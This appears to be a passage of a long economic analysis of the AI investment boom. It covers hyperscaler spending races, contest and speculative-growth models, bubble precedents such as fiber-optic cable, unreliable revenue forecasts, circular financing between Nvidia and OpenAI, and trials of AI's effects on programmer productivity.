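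### Why no company wants to spend less

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the "risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting," as Dubach recounts. In November 2025 he told the BBC that the AI boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including Google, would be immune if it ended badly. Alphabet later forecast that its capital expenditure in 2026 would be more than double that of 2025.

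Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, took a similar position in September 2025, saying that an AI bubble was "definitely" possible and that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly. Meta's spending is also on course to roughly double in 2026. Both men's positions are consistent, because a company in a race can think total spending is too high and still want a larger share of it.

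Goswami explains the asymmetry by saying that falling behind threatens a large company's existence, while overinvesting costs it only money. That fits Alphabet and Meta, which have enormous advertising profits, but not the developers. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and received $800 billion, there would be "no hedge on Earth" against bankruptcy. By November his company had nearly $900 billion of commitments, although they are spread over many years.

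#### Founders who cannot be outvoted

At some companies, outside shareholders lack the votes to stop an unprofitable race. As of 2025, Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta's shares but had about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of Alphabet's votes. Founders with this much control can keep spending through a fall in the share price that might get another chief executive fired.

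Founder control explains less of the spending than it seems to. Amazon expects to spend more than any other company in 2026 and Microsoft is not far behind Alphabet, yet neither Amazon nor Microsoft has a shareholder with close to a majority. Zuckerberg has also listened to investors before. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged Meta to cut its capital expenditure by at least $5 billion, and Meta spent about a tenth less in 2023 than in 2022. Voting control probably matters more for how long a company continues once investors turn against the spending.

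#### The belief that AI will be decisive

Winning looks much more valuable to people who expect AI to start improving itself. If AI systems take over AI research, a company with a small lead could use its better models to build the next ones faster and pull further ahead. In the contest model, this belief also increases how much spending improves a company's odds of winning.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a contest of this kind to three developers during a "takeoff," the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months when the developers race. It would last 69 months under a rule that set the same research effort for all of them, chosen to serve their joint interest. Each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the added risk of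 a catastrophe, which would hurt all of them.

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Adding developers makes each one race harder. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on pace.

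Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put half of their computing into research. His results therefore show how strong the incentive to race would have to be to produce that scenario, but they are not evidence that developers face one that strong. Experience up to late 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, and open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders, so no lead has yet lasted long enough to be worth an industry's profits.

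#### The United States and China

Governments are also racing each other. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) diagrams a cycle in which a rival state's growing AI power leads a government to support AI at home, which alarms the rival and leads it to do the same. The paper does not measure how strong these effects are, but recent policies fit the pattern. China set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) for its chip industry in May 2024. In July 2025, the Trump administration released an AI plan called *Winning the Race* and, on the same day, ordered faster permits for data centers and opened federal land to them. A tax law that month let American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year, which makes chips cheaper to buy, although the deduction covers far more than AI.

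Government support has limits. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she would like the government to provide a "backstop" for data center loans. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied the same day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees.

In the contest model, subsidies do not raise the firms' profits. If a government paid 20% of the cost, each of the five firms would build $200 billion of data centers instead of $160 billion, and the total would rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion. Each firm would still pay $160 billion and expect a profit of $40 billion. A government that mainly wants more computing than its rival may consider this worthwhile, but the model gives investors no reason to expect national rivalry to make the spending more profitable.

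### How optimism could sustain itself

The contest model assumes a prize of fixed size. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, studies what happens if the spending changes the economy and so what the spending is worth. The May 2026 version of his model, in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero 2026), has four steps.

1. Ordinarily, each additional machine is worth less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to use it. AI can do some of the workers' tasks, so buying AI is partly like hiring. As companies add AI and ordinary equipment together, each machine has as much labor to work with as before. The return on capital therefore stops falling, until a shortage of data, electricity or capable organizations prevents companies from using more AI.
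2. AI's earnings go to whoever owns it, so a larger share of income goes to owners of capital and a smaller share to workers.
3. Owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. More saving means more money looking for borrowers, which lowers interest rates.
4. Lower interest rates make it worthwhile to keep a larger stock of capital, including the AI that moved income to the owners in the first place.

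The interest rate that owners accept in the long run is R = ρ / (1 + θW). Here W is their wealth, ρ is the rate they would require if getting richer did not make them want to save more, and θ measures how strongly it does. Companies maintain a stock of capital only if each dollar of it earns at least R plus δ, the share that wears out each year. (The model multiplies this sum by a factor for the cost of installing equipment, which the examples below leave out.)

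Two stable outcomes can follow. In a low-capital economy, owners have too little wealth for interest rates to be low, so AI does not earn back its cost and nobody builds much of it. In a high-capital economy, interest rates are low enough for the same technology to be profitable. An economy slightly below the tipping point between these outcomes slides back to the first, while one slightly above it keeps growing toward the second.

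In the May version, optimism moves the economy to the high-capital outcome. Investors come to expect that outcome, and the price of existing capital rises above the cost of building more. Companies respond by building, AI spreads, and owners become richer. Interest rates stay high for a while because the boom uses up savings, and fall sharply only later. The high prices make the transition possible, and the growth eventually justifies them. The transition also requires investment to respond to prices at a moderate speed. If it responded too quickly, prices could not stay above the cost of building, and if it responded too slowly, the economy would not reach the high-capital outcome.

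#### What would end the boom

A loss of confidence among investors can be self-fulfilling. If prices drop far enough, companies stop building, the stock of capital shrinks, and the economy returns to the low-capital outcome that the pessimists expected, even if AI has not become any worse.

Higher funding costs can make the high-capital outcome impossible. Government deficits compete for the savings that the boom relies on, and lenders may charge AI companies more as their debts grow. Both raise the return that each dollar of capital must earn. The rising price of insurance against the hyperscalers' default, which Caballero cites, is a small sign of this.

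Faster obsolescence is probably the most serious of the three for AI. If ρ is 6% and a sixth of the equipment wears out each year, a dollar of capital must earn 23 cents a year while its owners have little wealth, and at least 17 cents however rich they become. Both outcomes are possible only if AI earns between 17 and 23 cents. If it earned more, companies would build without unusual optimism, and if it earned less, even optimism could not sustain a boom. If a third of the equipment wore out each year, the range would be 33 to 39 cents, so an investment that earned 20 cents could sustain a boom with six-year chips but not with three-year ones.

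By these numbers, the model also applies only to a narrow range of earnings. Wealthier savers can take at most 6 cents off the cost of holding a dollar of capital, while halving the chips' life adds 17. Amazon says its servers break even in about three years, which implies earnings of roughly 33 cents a year per dollar invested. That is enough to justify the spending without Caballero's mechanism if the equipment lasts six years, but it is at the very bottom of that range if the equipment lasts three.

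#### A change of mind about prices

Caballero has since changed his answer on whether the prices are rational. In the July 2026 version, rational investors who start in the low-capital economy stay there. The economy leaves that state only through a temporary overvaluation, which occurs because investors wrongly expect an extra return on AI. The belief fades as evidence comes in. Investors who began by expecting 6 extra percentage points a year might expect 4 after one year, 3 after two and 2 after four. If companies have installed enough capital by the time the belief becomes too weak to support the boom, prices fall but the economy keeps growing toward the high-capital outcome. Otherwise, prices crash and the economy returns to its low-capital state.

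In the model, the losses fall on the owners, who paid too much and cut their own consumption to finance the boom. Workers end up with their old wages if the transition fails, and with higher wages but a smaller share of national income if it succeeds. A real crash would hurt workers more. The model has no unemployment, and its workers own no shares, whereas many real workers hold AI companies' stock through their pensions.

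Caballero calls the May model "a possibility argument," and the figures in both versions are illustrative, not fitted to data. The model shows that prices can be too high even when the investment is worth having. It can't be used to tell from current data whether the economy is on the successful path, and Caballero revised its main conclusion about prices within two months, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

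### What a bust would leave behind

Historians of technology have long made a less mathematical version of this argument. The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that each technological revolution begins with an installation period, in which investment runs far ahead of productive use. A crash usually follows, and then decades in which society puts the new infrastructure to work. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* that new technologies need funding from people who don't calculate returns too carefully. Governments sometimes provide it, and so do speculators during bubbles. *Why Investors Shouldn’t Worry Too Much about the AI Bubble* (Shvets, 2025) applies the idea to AI and describes the main danger as individual investors putting everything they have into the boom.

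The usual example is fiber-optic cable. According to Goswami, American telecom companies laid about 80 million miles of it in the 1990s boom, and 85% to 95% was unused at the peak. They had believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. WorldCom, Global Crossing and others went bankrupt. Their cable stayed in the ground, and by 2003 sending data had become so cheap that companies could build businesses that would have cost too much before. It took roughly a decade to use up the spare capacity.

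Chips will not stay useful for a decade. In the earlier example of $730 billion, 65% goes to equipment and the buildings last 20 years. Here we assume that everything loses value evenly over its useful life.

| Time since purchase | Value left if equipment lasts six years | Value left if equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $454 billion (62%) | $217 billion (30%) |
| Six years | $179 billion (25%) | $179 billion (25%) |
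| Ten years | $128 billion (17%) | $128 billion (17%) |

If demand for AI arrived as late as demand for fiber did, an AI campus would lose over four-fifths of its value, and the rest would be in the buildings. Fiber cable with a 25-year life would have kept 60% of its value over the same period, although telecom companies had to replace the electronics at either end. Grid connections and other power equipment may be the most durable part of an AI campus, but they make up only about 5% of its cost.

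AI's advantage over fiber is that customers are using the chips now. Vacancy in Northern Virginia, the largest American data center market, fell below 1% in 2024, and computing was still scarce in 2026. But Goswami reports that chips in companies' own AI systems are often busy less than half the time, and argues that firms are sizing future data centers for AI agents that customers do not yet use in the necessary numbers. A bust around 2029 would probably leave a few years of very cheap computing. Researchers and new companies could do a lot with that if they were ready, but afterward somebody would have to buy new chips at full price. Caballero's high-capital economy also lasts only if replacing worn-out AI equipment is still profitable after the optimism has gone.

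Janeway thinks bubbles do much less damage when they stay in the stock market than when banks and other lenders finance them, because falling share prices make people poorer without necessarily making anyone default. AI investment fits the safer case less well now that the hyperscalers borrow so much, even though the record share sales of 2026 shifted part of the risk back to shareholders.

The longest-lasting product of the boom may be knowledge. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, better training methods account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Unlike chips, methods do not wear out. Companies would still have them after a crash, and so would rivals that had copied them or learned them from published research. AI investment is therefore more like investment in fiber than it would seem from the chips alone, and the people who benefit most will probably not be the ones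 who paid for it.

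## How expectations of AI's returns are formed

Most forecasts of AI revenue start with the sales and plans of a few developers. Cloud companies build capacity to meet those developers' orders, chip makers plan around the cloud companies' budgets, and analysts rely on what these companies tell investors. One developer's mistake about its future sales can therefore reappear in several forecasts that look independent.

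### Extending past growth

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026 that the company's revenue had closely followed its computing capacity, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. Capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while run-rate revenue rose from $6 billion to just over $20 billion. That is $10 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt in both years, which could lead people to expect the same from the next gigawatt, though the ratio may not hold.

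OpenAI orders more computing when it expects more sales, so the causation may run the other way. Even if the trend holds, revenue may not be enough to pay for the data centers. Goldman Sachs calculates that a data center's owner needs about $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt. OpenAI's total revenue per gigawatt was less than that, and that revenue must also cover staff.

Price changes can also disrupt a trend. Silicon Data's index of token prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and mid-August 2026, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. After a fall of that size, customers have to use about a third more AI for revenue to stay the same.

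Economists have found that people give too much weight to recent growth when they forecast. Greenwood and Shleifer, in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), compared surveys of American investors going back to 1963. Investors expected the highest returns after share prices had risen, but returns after those times tended to be low. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), Bordalo and colleagues found that the shares for which professional analysts forecast the fastest long-term earnings growth returned about 3% over the following year, compared with about 15% for the shares with the slowest forecast growth.

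People often make the opposite mistake when growth compounds. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed in 1975 that people who extend a series growing by a constant percentage guess far too low. Which mistake matters more for AI depends on whether its growth is still compounding. It was through mid-2026, and most outside forecasts were too low.

### Buying capacity before the customers arrive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI developers have to decide how much computing to buy long before they know their sales, because data centers take a year or two to build. He gave a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half to serve customers and half for research. The half that serves customers supports $150 billion of sales, which leaves a $50 billion profit before staff and other costs.

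Suppose a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue expects sales to triple in the next year, so it commits to spending $100 billion on enough computing to serve $150 billion of sales. Sales instead grow by half, to $75 billion. That growth would be excellent in most industries, but the developer still owes $100 billion for computing, so it loses $25 billion before paying salaries.

The table applies Amodei's ratios to three sizes of purchase. Each cell shows profit or loss before staff costs and, in parentheses, the value of the computing left over for research. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

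| Capacity bought for sales of | Computing bill | Customers want 75 | Customers want 100 | Customers want 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 25 (25) | 50 (17) | 100 (0) |
| 100 | 67 | 8 (42) | 33 (33) | 83 (17) |
| 150 | 100 | –25 (75) | 0 (67) | 50 (50) |

The smallest purchase makes the most money in every column, but it leaves the developer no computing for research, so the developer later falls behind and loses its customers to a better model. Amodei concluded from this that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand." Anthropic's results are consistent with this. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue more than doubled, and a loss in the third, after renting extra capacity at short notice.

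Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Buying enough computing to support that revenue would mean committing to about $1 trillion a year for five years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would then go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. He chose to buy enough computing to support "hundreds of billions, not trillions."

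Patel objected that this caution did not match Amodei's hunch that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away, since such AI would be worth almost any amount of computing. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He said the delay could be one year, two, or at the extreme five. His reasoning is sound, because a company that is 90% sure of its forecast should still refuse a contract that would destroy it in the other 10% of cases. He also said that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet," though he had an interest in appearing more careful than they were.

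Anthropic has since committed to far more. A September draft of its prospectus listed $518 billion of future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, according to an Axios report (Mills, 2026). By November the total was nearly $900 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same contracts. Revenue growth had slowed sharply by then. Commitments could rise this way if a company based its orders on last quarter's growth, but also if it had run short of computing, as Anthropic had.

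### Market sizes in a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public usually estimates its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer. SpaceX estimated its own at $28.5 trillion in its May 2026 filing, including the $26.5 trillion for AI mentioned earlier. *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by the consultancy capefearadvisors, quotes the passage and reconstructs where the numbers probably came from.

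| Part of the AI market | SpaceX's estimate | Probable basis |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | $22.7 trillion | An estimate of the whole digital economy |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | Forecast data center demand for 2030, at 2025 chip rental prices |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | About 5.5 billion people paying nearly $12 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | All digital advertising worldwide |

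The first row makes up 86% of the total and is the least relevant to AI. The consultancy traces it to the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and five other countries founded. The organization's definition of the digital economy includes online shopping, streaming, card payments and telephone networks, which people already pay for and which AI companies mostly do not sell. The organization's own figure seems to be nearer $28 trillion, and SpaceX may have subtracted China and Russia, which it left out of all its estimates.

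The second row has a sounder basis but depends on one price, the rent for AI chips. According to SpaceX's source for chip rents, the price of an hour on Nvidia's H100 fell from about $8 in early 2023 to $3.33 in late 2025. If it fell to $1.75 by 2030, the $2.4 trillion would be about half as large. Cloud prices rose in 2026, so a further fall is not certain.

SpaceX's AI business had $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Large market estimates make a small share sound modest. One percent of $26.5 trillion is $265 billion, about 80 times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI business and more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their third-quarter pace. SpaceX warned in the same filing that its market estimates "may prove to be inaccurate."

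Earlier claims of this kind have a poor record, with some too high and others too low, as Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) recounts. Uber claimed a $5.7 trillion market when it went public in 2019, and its revenue five years later was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that. The office company WeWork claimed $1.6 trillion the same year and then withdrew its share sale. Amazon's 1997 prospectus described only the worldwide book market, then worth $90 billion. Ryan Cummings, who expects AI revenue to come too late to justify the spending, called SpaceX's number "farcical." Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told Axios that regulators were very unlikely to challenge it.

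### When the supplier pays the customer

Signed orders look like better evidence than market estimates, but some of the money behind them comes from the seller. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan of this kind:

1. Nvidia would buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares, in stages, as OpenAI brought each new gigawatt of computing into service.
2. OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centers using Nvidia's equipment. Spread evenly, that is $10 billion of Nvidia's money per gigawatt.
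3. Nvidia expects to sell about $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt of its Rubin chips, the generation planned for the first site. OpenAI, or a cloud company renting to it, would place those orders.
4. Nvidia would record $40 billion of sales. The $10 billion would appear separately in its accounts as an investment, not as a discount.

An analyst who looked only at sales would see $40 billion of demand, a quarter of which Nvidia had funded. Nvidia could easily afford this because it keeps roughly three-quarters of each sale after the cost of making the equipment. The deal would also have helped both companies raise money, since a large order supports Nvidia's share price and a large investor supports OpenAI's valuation.

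Nvidia and OpenAI never turned the plan into a binding contract. Instead, Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in early 2026, with no schedule of payments per gigawatt. According to The Next Web, OpenAI raised $122 billion in that round at a valuation of $852 billion, which investors accepted because they expected very fast growth.

Circular financing does not make the demand false, because the other $30 billion per gigawatt would have had to come from elsewhere and OpenAI's customers do use the chips. But a supplier that invests in its customer could lose the investment and the orders together, so it matters whether the developer's own customers cover its computing bill. Anthropic's customers cover its bill, while OpenAI had an operating loss of about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, including stock pay. OpenAI therefore depends much more on investors,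 some of whom are also its suppliers.

Orders between AI companies cause a similar problem even when no investment is involved. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI business. An investor who buys SpaceX shares for its AI growth is therefore partly relying on Anthropic's sales forecast.

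The same forecasts also reach analysts through the companies that supply AI developers. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it expected $280 billion of revenue in 2030, against $13.1 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Upside. It used such forecasts to justify roughly $600 billion of planned spending on data centers. Cloud companies report their share of the contracts for this spending as order backlog, raise their capital expenditure, and tell analysts that demand exceeds supply. The analysts then raise their estimates for Nvidia. Treating the backlog, the capital expenditure and Nvidia's forecast sales as separate evidence therefore counts OpenAI's forecast three times.

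### How optimists set the price

Investors disagree about what AI companies are worth, and those with the highest estimates are the ones who buy. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and five investors estimate its value independently. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $30 billion, so about two-thirds of such estimates fall between $70 billion and $130 billion. The highest of the five estimates will be about $135 billion on average. If the investor who made it can buy all the shares on offer, the price can settle well above the true value even though the group as a whole is not too optimistic.

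The economist Edward Miller made this argument about ordinary shares in 1977. It depends on pessimists being unable to bet against the company, which is true of OpenAI, a private company whose shares few outsiders can borrow and sell. The argument also depends on how much money the company needs. If each investor has only a fifth of the money the company wants, the company has to lower its price until enough of them agree to buy.

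| Investors the company needs | Highest price they will all accept, on average |
|---|---|
| The most optimistic one | $135 billion |
| The top two | $115 billion |
| The top three | $100 billion |
| The top four | $85 billion |
| All five | $65 billion |

An AI developer that keeps raising more money therefore has to persuade less and less enthusiastic investors. OpenAI may have reached that point. It was struggling in December 2026 to fill a $20 billion funding round after cutting both the amount and the valuation, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

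Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offering price on the same day, which values the company at about $2.2 trillion. But Anthropic sold only about a 5% stake in November, so the buyers of that stake set the price for the whole company. Pessimists can now sell the shares short, which should pull the price closer to the average opinion over time.

Careful buyers bid less than their own estimate because they know they tend to win when they have overestimated. This protects them against their individual errors but not against errors they share. If every investor extends the same sales trend or trusts the same OpenAI forecast, even the most pessimistic of the five may overestimate.

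### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

On September 29, 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was nearing $70 billion and had grown more than 70% since the start of July. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to about $50 billion on OpenAI's usual basis. OpenAI had prepared the larger number for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic.

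Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Both methods follow accepted accounting rules. For the comparison, OpenAI restated its revenue using Anthropic's method.

The partners' cut alone can't explain the gap if OpenAI's terms resemble Anthropic's. Anthropic pays partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. At that rate, a $20 billion adjustment would imply $125 billion of partner sales, far more than OpenAI's total sales. OpenAI must either keep a much smaller share of its partner sales than Anthropic does or have added something else.

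Third-quarter revenue can be used to check the two numbers. With steady growth of 70% over the quarter, a final run rate of $50 billion implies revenue of about $9.7 billion, and a final run rate of $70 billion implies about $13.6 billion. OpenAI reported $10 billion. The growth rate that sources gave Mills was therefore probably right, but the level was calculated on a basis that OpenAI's accounts do not use.

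Readers had some reason to doubt the number before the correction. Axios had itself explained the accounting difference on September 3, in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI was then on track to exceed $40 billion, so reaching $70 billion by the end of the month would have meant an increase of up to 75% in four weeks.

The figure has hardly moved since. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, about 20% below its internal target. That implies a target of a little over $60 billion. Early users had disliked GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. When the news came out on December 4, shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, though the Nvidia chief executive's testimony to the Senate the day before was also hurting its shares. Investors were reacting to an anonymous account of an unaudited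 number, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates that number. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the company combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage, so the figure is partly a forecast.

### Which forecasts came true

Forecasts of AI revenue have missed in both directions. The table lists some of those that people have had time to check.

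| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 | 2024, by OpenAI | $13.1 billion |
| Combined run rate of about $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025, by outside forecasters | About $30 billion |
| One billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 | By OpenAI | Missed |
| OpenAI's revenue target for the first quarter of 2026 | By OpenAI | Missed |
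| Anthropic revenue of $20 billion to $50 billion in 2026 | December 2025, by Amodei | $33.3 billion in nine months, and a run rate of about $68 billion |
| OpenAI run rate of just over $60 billion at the end of November 2026 | By OpenAI | About $50 billion |

The forecasters in the second row answered a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends. Their forecasts were far too low, as forecasts that extend compounding growth often are. OpenAI alone ended 2025 at $21.4 billion in annualized revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026), and Anthropic added another $9 billion to $10 billion. The Decoder reports the two misses in the third and fourth rows.

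Amodei considered and rejected a forecast that proved better than his own, at least on run rate. He told an interviewer in December 2025 that someone "really dumb" would extend Anthropic's trend from $10 billion to $100 billion, and that he did not believe it, according to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*. By October 2026, people familiar with the company expected its run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. Actual revenue for the year will be lower. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, it will be about $50 billion, the top of his range.

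Outsiders underestimated how much AI would earn in total, while OpenAI overestimated its own share in 2026. Anthropic took much of the difference. This should worry cloud companies that signed contracts with one developer more than those with several as customers. It also makes OpenAI's forecast of $280 billion in 2030 look demanding. Reaching it from a run rate of $50 billion at the end of 2026 would take growth of about 54% a year for four years, and the company has had almost no growth in the past two months.

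Forecasters have also been too cautious about what AI can do. In predictions the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Many optimists take such results as a reason to discount cautious revenue forecasts, although a company can earn less than expected even when its models improve faster than expected, as happened to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

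### What lenders, executives and economists expect

People who do not sell AI or own its shares have less reason to be hopeful about it. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charge AI companies about the same interest margin as other borrowers, even after accounting for the size, length and collateral of the loans and the borrower's age and location. They see a conflict between calm lenders and hopeful shareholders.

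Both groups could be right, because a lender gets nothing extra if a company does very well. For example, two companies might each have a 5% chance of failing. The first is worth $100 billion if it survives. The second has an 85% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $500 billion. A lender who expects full repayment unless the company fails would charge both the same. A shareholder should pay $95 billion for the first and $135 billion for the second. Ordinary loan prices are therefore evidence that lenders don't expect AI companies to fail unusually often, but they don't show that the shares are too expensive.

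Government bonds are a better test of whether investors expect AI to make everyone much richer soon. If they did, they would have less reason to save now, and long-term interest rates should rise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi measured American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Bond investors do not seem to have taken the new models as signs of an approaching boom, although the study covers few releases and ends before AI revenue rose sharply.

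Professional investors do not always act on their doubts. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey, more fund managers thought companies were investing too much than too little, for the first time in about twenty years. Yet the same managers were holding unusually little cash. They may have expected to sell before everyone else, which Owen Lamont considers one sign of a bubble.

Executives who buy AI expect useful but moderate gains. Yotzov and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI* (2026), surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A gain of that size would be worth about $430 billion a year across the American economy and about $1.7 trillion across the world economy. Callum Williams compared independent estimates of the AI revenue required by 2030, which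 ranged from $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion, more than businesses could pay out of gains this small. The executives answered before most of 2026's growth in AI sales and may since have become more hopeful.

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters similar questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The typical economist expected considerable progress in AI by 2030 but economic growth fairly close to its usual pace. Forecasts of growth at the usual pace have a good record, because growth rates in rich countries seldom change much, but they will miss any real break from the trend.

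In *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, Bazilian (July 2026) listed four things that would show whether the buildout was working: how fully companies use the data centers, how much cash they generate, how much debt investors will absorb, and how quickly new sites get electricity. He considered all four unresolved. Third-quarter results improved the outlook for data center use, since computing was still scarce, but worsened it for cash generation, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than their operations brought in.

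## What studies show about AI's effects on work

Much of the revenue needed to recoup spending on data centers will have to come from employers, who will pay no more for AI than it is worth to them. AI can benefit them by saving staff time, reducing the number of staff they need, or letting them do work they could not do before. Evidence about AI's effects on work is therefore also evidence about future AI revenue.

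An office worker might cost her employer $100,000 a year in pay and benefits. If AI saves her 3% of her time, a little over an hour a week, that time is worth at most $3,000 a year to the employer, and it is worth that much only if she spends it on something as useful as the rest of her work. The employer can't easily save the money by cutting staff, since it would take about 33 people saving 3% each to make one job unnecessary.

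### Programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

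For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they thought they had needed about 80, but they had actually needed 119. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the programmers were clearly wrong about their own speed. This error is the trial's most useful result because many studies of AI at work only ask people how much time they save.

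The slowdown finding is out of date. The programmers in the first trial mostly used models from early 2025, and they already knew their projects so well that AI could give them little help. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out a small one.

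METR thinks the true gain from AI is probably larger than its later trial measured, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI for $50 an hour, a third of what the first trial paid. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

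Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven take nine hours each and three take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If she leaves the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the researchers see 70 hours fall to 63 and report a saving of 10%.

Timing the work had also become difficult because programmers did other things while an AI agent ran. METR is now considering shorter trials with higher pay, tasks that participants cannot choose, and assigning each programmer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated the gain at 5% to 25%, depending on the programmer and the task.

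People's own estimates are far higher. Technical workers told METR in 2026 that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, by median estimates. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

One sign of large gains comes from engineers' code rather than workers' opinions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the code that engineers contributed to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of working days, a single engineer produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models made those time estimates, and the people building Codex are probably among its most skilled users.

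### Whole pieces of office work

Epoch AI also tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt, and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

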